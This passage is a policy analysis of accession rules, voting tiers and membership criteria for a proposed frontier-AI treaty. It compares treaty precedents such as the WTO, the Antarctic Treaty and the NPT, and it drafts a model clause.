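The simplest clause gives outsiders a right to join. Under the 1963 test ban, a state that had not signed before the treaty took effect "may accede to it at any time", and existing parties have no vote on its admission. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life beyond national waters, shows how fast a treaty open to all can grow. It opened for signature in September 2023 and took effect in January 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*). By 23 September that year it had 100 parties (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). Nobody screened them, and admitting states without screening would be riskier in an agreement that gave members access to advanced chips.

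WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, opens membership to all states and sets no criteria (Article 10), but its Council must approve each application. The Council seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would be a quorum and as few as 18 could admit a new member. WAICO's text is public, and the law professor Magliveras (2026) has analysed it article by article.

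The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and China has supplied one. Magliveras warns that in a three-member organisation a single vote could carry a decision if only two members attended and one abstained. The lack of criteria has not hurt recruitment. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists China among the original 29 signatories, which means a 38th state has signed since July. But WAICO sets no limits on AI that applicants would have to meet.

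### Entry by invitation

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 31, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other states to accede, but only after consulting the parties and "obtaining their unanimous consent". States that helped to write the convention need no invitation. A note by the Council of Europe (2025) lists eleven such states that are not Council members, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Israel, as well as the European Union.

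The Committee may invite other states only once the convention is in force, which takes five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). India, Brazil and South Korea therefore have to wait for at least four more ratifications before they can be invited. A frontier AI agreement could avoid this delay by accepting applications from the day the founders sign.

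An invitation can also come quickly if one government controls the list. India was not part of Pax Silica in December 2025, but the US ambassador announced in January that it would be invited, and it signed the following month (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). Pax Silica publishes no admission criteria that a candidate could prepare to meet, so Bhandari had to ask what had changed in two months.

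The agreement behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has a stricter accession clause. Any state or international organisation may join "following a unanimous decision of the Council", which also sets the conditions, according to the text published by Garant, a Russian legal database. ITER's members include the United States, China and Russia, so the first two have already accepted this rule for one shared technology and might use it again for AI.

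### Negotiated terms and published tests

A newcomer joins the World Trade Organization "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". It first describes its trade rules to a working party that any member may join. It then bargains over tariffs and services with each member that asks, and any concession it makes to one member applies to all members. Finally, the members approve the whole package. The WTO's founding agreement requires a two-thirds majority, but in practice members seek consensus.

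China applied to join GATT, the WTO's predecessor, in July 1986 and joined the WTO in December 2001. It accepted average tariff ceilings of about 9% on industrial goods and 15% on farm goods. It also accepted terms that did not apply to existing members. For 12 years other members could restrict surges of Chinese imports under a looser test than usual, and for 15 years they could use special price comparisons when accusing Chinese exporters of dumping. Members also reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years and then held a final review.

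Russia took 19 years to join the World Trade Organization, from June 1993 to August 2012. It concluded 57 bilateral agreements on goods and 30 on services, and accepted a tariff ceiling averaging 7.8%, below the 10% its actual tariffs had averaged. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, withheld its consent until November 2011. It consented after Switzerland brokered a deal on monitoring trade through two breakaway Georgian regions.

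WTO members could wait because applicants wanted access to their markets. In AI, waiting may favour the applicant, which can keep developing its systems while it negotiates. A well-equipped outsider might catch up in about two years, so an accession that took as long as Russia's would come too late. The WTO's yearly reviews of China are still worth copying, because they let members admit a state they did not fully trust and check on it afterwards.

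Published criteria can shorten the bargaining, but they leave any veto in place unless the text removes it. A port inspection agreement for West and Central Africa lists its criteria in an annex but still requires "the consent of all Authorities" that have accepted the agreement, according to the text on i-law. The African Intellectual Property Organization asks applicants to join several other treaties first, and its council then decides by simple majority, with a tie counting as rejection, according to the clause reproduced by ICT Policy Africa.

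The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, has a lighter test for joining. According to its membership page, applicants submit a letter from a minister or ambassador endorsing the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and a steering committee then assesses the application. Any government can write such a letter, so a treaty that limits AI training would still need evidence of the applicant's conduct.

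### What unanimity costs

Suppose each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of objecting to a candidate. If admission requires unanimous agreement, the candidate gets in with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance of objection, that probability is 82% for a group of ten and 38% for a group of 48, the size of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where opposition led by China has blocked India's bid.

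| Members | Chance that each objects | Admitted under unanimity | Admitted by a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 48 | 2% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 48 | 5% | 9% | over 99.9% |

For a candidate to have a 90% chance of unanimous approval by 48 members, each member's chance of objecting would have to be about 0.2%. Under a two-thirds rule, 17 members would have to object to keep a candidate out.

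Real objections are political and come in clusters, which changes these numbers. If the 48 members voted as three blocs of 16, each with a 2% chance of objecting, unanimity would admit 94% of candidates instead of 38%. But a candidate with a committed enemy among the members has almost no chance under unanimity, however small the group, and a rival with large data centres is both the most likely to have such an enemy and the most useful to admit. Clustering also weakens the two-thirds rule, because a bloc of 17 could reject any candidate it disliked.

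A two-thirds rule would also worry China. If the founders were the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, four of the six votes would admit a new member, and the United States and its partners would have five.

The WTO offers an alternative to the veto. A member that cannot accept a newcomer may declare, before the others approve its entry, that the rules will not apply between the two of them. The United States made this declaration about Russia and kept it in force for Russia's first four months as a member. A similar clause in an AI agreement could let a member withhold chips or technical help from a newcomer it distrusted, but the training limit would still have to bind both.

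### Membership of rival bodies

An accession clause can also require a state to stay out of competing groups. News reports in August 2026 described a draft US letter saying that states could not belong to both Pax Silica and a rival initiative. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) described growing pressure on Kazakhstan to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO.

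It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. In September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as the only country to have joined both. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the same broadcaster, said the Kazakh government was reportedly being asked to decide. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November. That might mean Washington would rather leave such states out of its newer texts than expel them, but the Netherlands did not sign either.

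A ban on double membership makes some sense where members share technology, because a state in both groups could pass it from one to the other. But an agreement meant to restrain AI everywhere would lose states it needs. WAICO and Pax Silica have about 62 different members between them, and excluding WAICO's members would exclude China. Membership also reveals little about how a state behaves, since WAICO does not require its members to share chips or relax safety rules.

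Drafters can instead prohibit only commitments that conflict with the agreement. In Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each NATO member promises "not to enter into any international engagement in conflict with this Treaty". The trade agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018 went further. If one of them made a free-trade deal with a "non-market" country (in practice, mainly China), the other two could end the agreement with six months' notice and continue without it. NATO's wording would suit an AI agreement better because it forbids conflicting commitments without penalizing membership in other agreements.

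### The European Union and Taiwan

A clause that admits only "states" leaves out the EU, which makes much of its members' law on AI. The usual solution is to admit regional organisations as well. FAO's *GFCM Agreement*, which covers Mediterranean fisheries, admits an organisation to which a member state "has transferred competence" over the subject. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention by itself, and none of its 27 member states has signed. The EU committed in a declaration to apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act.

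For chip controls, the Netherlands would have to join as well as the EU. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines.

Voting rights need careful drafting when the EU and its member states both belong to an agreement. In the assembly of the Marrakesh Treaty, which gives blind readers access to books, the EU has a single vote, according to KEI (2024). In the WTO, it has one vote for each member state in the organisation, currently 27. If an AI agreement followed the WTO rule and had 13 other parties, the EU would hold 27 of 40 votes and could win every two-thirds vote alone.

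Taiwan raises a harder problem, because chip controls would have to cover its factories but only about a dozen governments recognise it as a state. If the UN Secretary-General were the treaty's depositary, the keeper of its records, UN practice would rule out Taiwan's accession. The test ban treaty avoided this question by having three depositaries. Even with that arrangement, chip inspections would require members to deal directly with Taiwan's authorities.

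The WTO admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. It had applied in 1990, and GATT's members had agreed in 1992 that China should enter first. The name and the order of entry made Taiwan's membership acceptable to Beijing. China and Taiwan also both belong to the commission that manages Pacific tuna, where Taiwan is a "fishing entity" that has agreed in writing to follow the rules.

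If Beijing refused any such formula, inspectors could still work in Taiwan without Taiwan becoming a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has long monitored Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan would then have duties but no vote, which its government might resist.

### A model clause

The following clause assumes an agreement with reporting duties in Part II and a training limit and chip controls in Part III.

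> 1. Any State may accept Part II at any time by notifying the Depositary.
> 2. A State may apply to join Part III from the day the founding members sign. The Inspectorate shall certify within 120 days whether the applicant's law contains the duties in Part III, and whether its declared data centres have passed a trial inspection.
> 3. A certified applicant becomes a party to Part III after 60 days, unless more than one third of the parties to that Part object in writing and show that the applicant fails a test in paragraph 2. The parties shall not demand any other concession.
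> 4. A regional organisation may join alongside its member States, but has no vote in addition to theirs.
> 5. A customs territory that controls its own chip exports may accept this Agreement by written declaration, with the same duties and votes as a State. Its acceptance does not affect its legal status.
> 6. A party may belong to other AI organisations, but shall not accept an obligation that conflicts with this Agreement.

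Paragraph 1 has no test because a state that reports incidents places little burden on the other members. Part III needs one, since its parties would be trusting each other's data centres. The deadlines in paragraphs 2 and 3 add up to about six months, so an applicant could join well before it caught up with the members. Meeting these deadlines would require an inspectorate with enough staff, which a new agreement would not have at first.

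Silence counts as consent under paragraph 3, so opponents have to organise and give reasons. A determined bloc could still invent a technical fault, but it would have to argue against a published inspection result. The ban on other concessions prevents the kind of bargaining that Russia went through. It also prevents useful bargaining, for example over how quickly an applicant must close an oversized cluster, so the tests would have to cover such cases.

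Paragraph 4 lets the EU and the Netherlands both join without counting anyone twice. Paragraph 5 uses the WTO's formula for Taiwan but leaves the choice of Taiwan's name to the negotiators, who would probably have to settle it with Beijing before anything else. Paragraph 6 lets members of WAICO or Pax Silica join without leaving those groups.

Washington or Beijing might still refuse to found an agreement that could admit a state over its objection. Allowing each to delay an admission once, by up to six months, would be a smaller concession than a veto. Even with that delay, an applicant that passed the tests would become a party within about a year.

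## Giving members different rights: consultative parties, observers and adherents

An agreement can admit many states but give a vote only to those with the most at stake. This might satisfy the United States and China while still binding the other members. The Antarctic Treaty has worked this way since 1961.

### Two classes of party

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, all of them active on the continent during the international research programme of 1957–58. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and the seven countries that claim Antarctic territory. The treaty left those claims unresolved, banned military activity and nuclear explosions, and guaranteed freedom of research. Any UN member may join, and the treaty now has 58 parties, according to the Chilean law professor Ferrada (2026) in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*.

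Only 29 of the Antarctic Treaty's parties, the consultative parties, take part in decisions. Twelve are the original signatories, whose place is permanent, and the other 17 joined later and qualified. Under Article IX of *The Antarctic Treaty* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1961), a later party has this right only "during such time as" it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The article gives setting up a station and sending an expedition as examples, but does not define how much research is substantial or specify who should judge.

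Only consultative parties can appoint inspectors, who may enter any station at any time, including those of parties without a vote. American inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in January 2026, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The consultative parties can also amend the treaty by unanimous agreement. Any other party that fails to ratify an amendment within two years after it takes effect counts as having withdrawn.

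The Antarctic Treaty binds consultative and non-consultative parties equally, as *Non-State Actors, Non-Consultative Parties and their Participation* points out. Non-consultative parties have been able to attend the treaty's meetings since 1983, but only 15 of the 29 attended the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima. *Ireland and the Antarctic Treaty System* notes that Ireland might consider the legal and administrative work of acceding a poor use of resources, since accession would give it no share in decisions.

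### How a state earns a vote

In 1977 Poland became the first country besides the original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty to ask for consultative status, and the existing members had to invent a procedure. Britain wanted members to decide whether to admit an applicant. The United States wanted them only to acknowledge that the applicant had met the treaty's test, because the treaty says such a state "shall be entitled" to take part. The American view prevailed, but with the condition that every consultative party must agree to the acknowledgement (Shibata 2024, *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*). In practice, this gives each of them a veto.

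An applicant notifies the US government, which keeps the treaty's records, and describes its past and planned research. The US government circulates the application, and the consultative parties discuss it at their next meeting and decide by consensus. Since 1998, applicants have also had to join the treaty's Environmental Protocol first.

For many years the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties usually expected an applicant for consultative status to have a permanent station. *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (Pannatier, 1994) describes how this changed. In October 1989 Ecuador and the Netherlands both failed to win consensus. Ecuador opened a station on Greenwich Island the following March and gained its vote in November 1990. The Netherlands gained its vote the same day on the basis of research its scientists had done alone or with other countries' expeditions.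 It had not built a station and planned to rent space at Poland's.

### Malaysia's challenge and the minerals convention

In 1982 Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations against the Antarctic Treaty. The campaign's supporters argued that Antarctica was part of the common heritage of mankind and that a small group of states had no right to run it. Malaysia's ambassador, Zain-Azraai, described the consultative parties' powers as exclusive, total and unaccountable. In a 1984 UN debate, Antigua and Barbuda objected to having to "abide by decisions made without our involvement".

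On 12 September 1983 the consultative parties gave votes to two of the most influential developing countries, Brazil and India. Brazil had acceded to the treaty in 1975 and India 24 days before the decision. Neither had a station in Antarctica. China acceded in June 1983 and gained its vote in October 1985. Pannatier interprets the admission of Brazil and India as an answer to the treaty's critics, and judges that the research of all three countries was well below the level of the first two successful applicants.

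The campaign continued after these admissions. In November 1983 a committee of the General Assembly debated Antarctica for nine hours, and the following month the Assembly unanimously asked the Secretary-General for a report, as Beck recounts. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* traces Malaysia's gradual shift from challenging the treaty system to working with the consultative parties by 2004. Malaysia acceded to the treaty in 2011 but still has no vote.

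Mining made the dispute more serious because the consultative parties were writing rules for minerals that other states thought belonged to everyone. They finished the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in 1988, and its preamble refers to their "special responsibility" for the continent. The convention never took effect. Australia and France, which both claim Antarctic territory, turned against it in 1989. Their power as individual members to refuse it led the consultative parties to adopt a stricter rule two years later, the Environmental Protocol, which bans mining.

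### Canada, Belarus and Türkiye

No state has gained consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty since the Czech Republic in 2014. Hughes, Gray and Ager (2024), in *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty*, call the repeated failures of Venezuela, Belarus and Canada to gain it since then unprecedented. They find that the very low research output that members accepted more than 20 years ago no longer seems to be enough, but they expect several applicants to be well placed once geopolitical tensions ease.

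Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019. After it supported Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its application had little chance, because Ukraine is a consultative party. The report of the 2024 meeting recorded that many parties saw no prospect of agreement "under current political circumstances". Ferrada notes that this was the first time the geopolitical context had appeared in the official record. Shibata warns that members could use the same reasoning against any future applicant they accused of violating the UN Charter. This reasoning is also harsher on applicants than on members, since Russia has kept its vote throughout.

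Canada applied for consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty in 2021. Russia and China questioned whether it did enough research in Antarctica, where it has no station. Canada's case is strong if judged by publications. Gray and Hughes (2016), in *Demonstration of "substantial research activity" to acquire consultative status*, counted 713 Antarctic papers with at least one Canadian author between 2011 and 2015. The median for consultative parties was 397, and the Czech Republic, which qualified during that period, had 153. But the treaty requires research conducted "there", and some parties objected in 2024 that Canada had reported few activities of its own on the continent.

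At Hiroshima in May 2026, the consultative parties considered applications from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye but accepted none. Japan, the host, asked members to judge each application on its own merits. According to the Odessa Journal, a Ukrainian publication, India argued that members should accept all the applicants or none, while Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye and wanted to postpone Belarus. The meeting did not hear Colombia's application because of procedural problems. All four states must wait for the next meeting, in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

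Linking the applications gives each side a way to punish the other. A deal to admit all the applicants might end the deadlock, but Ukraine would have to accept Belarus while Russia was still fighting in Ukraine.

### What the Antarctic design achieved and what it rewarded

The treaty gave control to states that were active in Antarctica and admitted newcomers without a renegotiation. It has also kept the United States, Russia and China in the same system, where each can inspect the others. But of the 17 current consultative parties that were added later, 14 had qualified by the end of 1990, and only three have qualified since.

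Adding members may have made it harder to add more. If each member independently had a 2% chance of objecting, an applicant would have a 78% chance of unanimous approval from the original 12 members, but only a 56% chance from 29.

The research test also encouraged states to build stations, which are easier to show to other governments than good science. About half of all Antarctic stations are now on the northern Antarctic Peninsula and its nearby islands, where they compete with wildlife for scarce ice-free ground. Gray and Hughes found that the number of beds at a country's stations did not reliably predict how much research it published. Over five years, output ranged from 0.29 papers per bed to 41.3 for the Netherlands, which used a British station.

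Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty implies that a later party can lose its vote if its research declines, but the treaty provides no way to review this. Decisions require consensus, so a member would have to agree that its own work was inadequate before it could lose its vote. The 12 original signatories do not have to do any research to keep theirs.

The same consensus rule applies to environmental protection. At the Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Similarly, the commission that manages Antarctic marine life has failed to create a new protected area for ten years in a row, Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*.

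An AI agreement could adopt the Antarctic Treaty's two classes of party without its consensus rule. It would need a better test for consultative status than running a research station, and its drafters would have to decide what to offer states that do not pass.

### Observers, associates and adherents

Many organisations offer something less than full membership. An observer usually attends meetings without a vote, and an adherent applies a group's rules without being a member. The meaning of "associate" varies between organisations. Associate members of the World Health Organization (WHO) may speak in its assembly but not vote, while associates in the OECD's work on international tax take part on an equal footing with OECD members. A treaty that uses any of these titles therefore has to list the rights that come with each one.

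| Status | Attend | Speak | Vote | Receive information | Accept inspection | Be bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic consultative party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antarctic non-consultative party | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WTO observer government | Most meetings | Usually after members | No | Main documents | No | No |
| WHO associate member | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
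| Missile Technology Control Regime adherent | Outreach meetings | At those meetings | No | Briefings and rule changes | No | Politically |
| OECD AI Principles adherent outside the OECD | By invitation | When invited | No | Yes | No | Politically |

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of 35 states that limit exports of missiles and related technology. It decides by consensus, so every member has a veto. A state can become an adherent instead of a member by declaring that it will apply the group's guidelines and control list, including later changes. Estonia and Latvia have done this. They get briefings and technical contacts, and the regime gets two more countries with matching export rules without adding vetoes. But adherents have no say in changes to the list, and nobody inspects their customs offices to check that they enforce the rules.

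In 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles as a recommendation that governments promote transparent, secure and accountable AI. The recommendation has no legal force. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the EU and non-members such as Brazil and Argentina. Adherence spread easily because it required little. Only the OECD's council can change the text, and non-members have no vote there.

For frontier AI, adherent status would be most useful for chip controls. A country through which traders could resell chips needs to license exports and check buyers, but it does not need a vote on how large training runs may be. Unlike a missile-regime adherent, it should have to let inspectors examine its import and export records in exchange for access to advanced chips. Adherent status could also cover Taiwan if Beijing refused every arrangement for Taiwanese membership.

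Observer status suits a government that is still deciding whether to join. It could see how inspections work before opening its own data centres to inspectors. But it might stay an observer indefinitely, with access to information and no duties. The WTO generally expects observer governments to begin accession talks within five years. An AI agreement would need a much shorter limit, perhaps one year, because a well-equipped outsider could catch up quickly. Observers should receive general findings but not technical details that would help them build frontier systems.

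Members can create tiers without planning to, as Pax Silica has done by adding a separate text that only ten governments signed. If the statuses are written down, a state can at least see what it would gain by moving to a higher one.

### Why votes should not depend on compute

Compute seems the closest equivalent to Antarctic research as a test for consultative status. It roughly measures a state's stake in frontier AI, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge science. But while the Antarctic test led to too many stations as a side effect, a compute test would encourage the buildup of compute that a limit on AI development is meant to prevent.

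If an agreement gave a vote to every state with at least 100,000 advanced chips, a government with 80,000 could gain one by adding 20,000. That would cost $2 billion at $100,000 a chip, roughly the price implied by projections for the largest supercomputers of 2030. The incentive to build would be stronger than it was in Antarctica, because a data centre can recover much of its cost by renting out computing power, while an Antarctic station earns almost nothing. The extra chips would also remain if the agreement collapsed.

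Weighting votes by compute removes the threshold but gives members more voting power for every chip they add. It would also give the United States control. With 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, it could win a two-thirds vote alone, while China, with about 10%, could not block any decision. China would have strong reason to refuse such terms or to build compute as fast as possible.

### Other ways to earn a vote

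Giving votes to states that accept inspection would reward openness and give no state a reason to buy chips to qualify. But a country without large data centres gives up nothing by promising to admit inspectors. If the promise alone earned a vote, nearly every state could have one, and the United States and China would be heavily outnumbered on rules for their own laboratories. Inspection works better as a condition for keeping a vote than as the only requirement for getting one. A state that turned inspectors away would lose its vote until it let them in, and the rule would have to cover the founders too. The United States and China might accept this because each wants to be sure of access to the other's sites.

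**Hosting monitored data centres.** If the test counts monitored chips, states will build more data centres to pass it, as they would under a compute threshold. A test based on the share of a state's chips that are monitored can have the same effect. A state with one million chips, 600,000 of them monitored, has a share of 60%. It could raise that to 80% by opening more of its existing sites to inspectors, or by building new monitored sites with another million chips and keeping its unmonitored sites closed to inspectors. The test should instead require monitoring at every site above a fixed size. A state could then not make up for an unmonitored large site by building new ones, and a state with no large sites would pass without having to build any.

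**Funding safety research.** A fixed fee would favour rich countries, so the contribution should depend on national income. At 0.002% of annual output, a $1 trillion economy would pay $20 million and a $10 billion economy $200,000. Governments could still cheat by relabelling ordinary AI research as safety research, much as some states built Antarctic stations that produced little science. A common fund that chose its own projects would prevent most of this. The fund would have to choose carefully, because some safety methods also make AI systems more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved but also much more useful. The fund's researchers would also need computing power, which they could rent at sites that inspectors already monitor.

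These tests would work best together. A state could earn a vote by opening all its large sites to inspection, accepting checks on its chip trade and paying into the fund. The inspectorate should review each member every year and publish the result, and a member's vote should lapse automatically if it fails. If members had to decide whether to suspend a vote, they would protect their allies, and under consensus the failing member could block the decision.

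Many small states could pass all three tests, so the United States and China would want some protection against being outvoted. MIRI's two-member Executive Council would provide it. A narrower safeguard would require both countries' consent only to loosen the training limit or change how inspectors handle their laboratories' secrets. Those changes would also need the support of a majority of the other voting members. Each superpower could stop the other from weakening the limit, but neither could block a new member or a stricter reporting rule.

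Naming the two countries in the text, rather than defining them by how much compute they have, would prevent other states from gaining the same privilege by building more. The drawback is that each country would keep the privilege even if it fell behind, as the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept theirs.

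## Deciding whether to fix membership tiers by date

A treaty can also create a privileged group by setting a date instead of naming its members. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does this in Article IX(3), which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device "prior to 1 January 1967" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (in the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China.

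The five may keep their weapons but must not give them to anyone or help other states build them. All other parties must not have nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

### Why the negotiators chose a date that had passed

American and Soviet negotiators published the definition in a joint draft on 24 August 1967, nearly eight months after the cut-off date. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which American embassies presented to other governments, explains that the clause was meant to stop the number of nuclear-weapon states from rising. Without a date, a party could have built a bomb, exploded it and claimed the rights of the upper tier. The memo justifies the date by citing a UN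 resolution of late 1966 that urged all states to do nothing that would spread nuclear weapons during the talks.

Kumar, writing on India's rejection of the treaty, asks why India did not test before 1967. One likely reason is that India had no device ready. It also could not have rushed to meet the deadline, which first appeared in a draft after the date had passed.

The date gave the top status to China and France, which had no part in writing the treaty. Both had tested bombs before the cut-off but did not join until 1992. The requirement that a state had "exploded" a weapon also mattered for Israel, which is commonly believed to have had working weapons before the treaty opened for signature (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*) but has never acknowledged a test.

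Changing the date would require approval from a majority of the 190 parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors. The same states would then have to ratify the change, which would bind only the parties that ratified it. China could therefore block India's promotion to nuclear-weapon state, as could any of about 30 other governments. In *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999) recalls that the two superpowers deliberately made amendment difficult, despite objections from several non-nuclear states. The parties have never amended the text, according to Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

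### What happened to the states on the wrong side of the line

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested again in 1998, when Pakistan also tested. After the 1998 tests, the UN Security Council recalled that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Both countries, and Israel, can still join, but only as non-nuclear states, which would mean dismantling their weapons and opening their nuclear material to inspection. None has done so. India lost nuclear trade for decades because it stayed out. Weiss judges in *India and the NPT* that this significantly slowed its nuclear power programme and hurt other high-technology industries.

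South Africa built several nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. They also gave them up and joined as non-nuclear states.

North Korea joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in 1985 and later left. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* reports that there is still no definitive legal opinion on whether North Korea remains a party. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

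### Did the line limit the spread of weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine have them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published in 2021 by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that only one country had withdrawn from the treaty in 50 years and that none had produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections.

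These figures do not show that the treaty caused the restraint. States with little interest in the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign, and several that might have wanted it were under American military protection. Statistical studies that tried to separate these causes have produced different results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

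It is even harder to credit the cut-off date rather than the inspections. South Africa is the most useful case because it already had nuclear bombs and could not join the treaty without giving them up. But it disarmed while its government was ending apartheid and trying to escape international isolation, so the cut-off was at most one reason among several. The rule also has limits, since half a century without recognition as a nuclear-weapon state has not persuaded India to disarm.

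### Did it entrench inequality?

Many governments objected to the NPT's two tiers from the start. Argentina's representatives called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", as the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* recounts. France complained that the treaty approved the supremacy of some countries over the rest. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the disarmament promise in Article VI to the non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

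That promise had little effect at first. American and Soviet stockpiles grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 61,000 in 1985. They had fallen to roughly 12,000 by 2020, but most of the reduction came after the end of the Cold War. China's stockpile grew from about 230 warheads around the time it joined to 400 in 2020.

Some non-nuclear states had wanted a treaty that would expire. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave notice. Switzerland warned that it was hard to accept permanent duties in a field that changed so unpredictably. Australia's prime minister objected even to 25 years, because the country "cannot know how the situation will develop in the area" (National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*).

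The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty compromised by agreeing to hold a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Neither option could end the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, giving up the chance to bargain over later renewals.

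The treaty's review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed outcome, but this is weak evidence that states resent the tiers. Goodman points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2026 the issue was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran rejected it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Inequality still played some part, because Iran also protested that two nuclear-armed states had attacked its inspected facilities.

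### A frozen list and an equal ban

The 1992 UN climate convention fixed its tiers by listing countries. Annex I names the industrialised states and the former communist economies of Europe, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for countries in that group. Countries did not move onto the list by growing richer or polluting more, and none could be added without its consent. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 and China became the world's largest emitter in the 2000s, but both stayed off the list.

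In the NPT, the upper tier has more freedom, so a fixed line keeps out states that want to enter it. In the climate convention, the upper tier had more duties, so the fixed list let growing economies avoid them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 stopped using the lists to decide who must limit emissions and asked every party to set its own target. (The ozone treaty had instead used a measured level of consumption to decide which developing countries got extra time.)

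The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no privileged tier. Every party must declare and destroy its chemical weapons and accept inspection. States with stockpiles got a timetable for destroying them, originally ten years from 1997, but no right to keep them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both long after that deadline. NTI's *NPT Tutorial* notes that this convention has even more parties than the NPT.

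Equal treatment was easier to agree on for chemical weapons because most armed forces had come to see little military use for them, whereas governments see frontier AI as militarily useful. Equal duties do not guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

### Three rules applied to one state

Suppose states sign an AI agreement on 1 January 2028. It caps training for most members but licenses an upper tier to continue frontier development under inspection. It defines a frontier system by a fixed level of capability. State F has no such system when it signs but is on course to train one by 1 January 2030.

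With a past cutoff date, the agreement licenses only states that had a frontier system before, say, 1 January 2027. State F has no reason to hurry, because nothing it does can earn a licence. In 2030 it must give up its planned system or leave. If the agreement had the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, state F could give notice on 1 September 2029 and train its system on schedule as a non-party. It could return later only by giving the system up, which is the offer India has refused.

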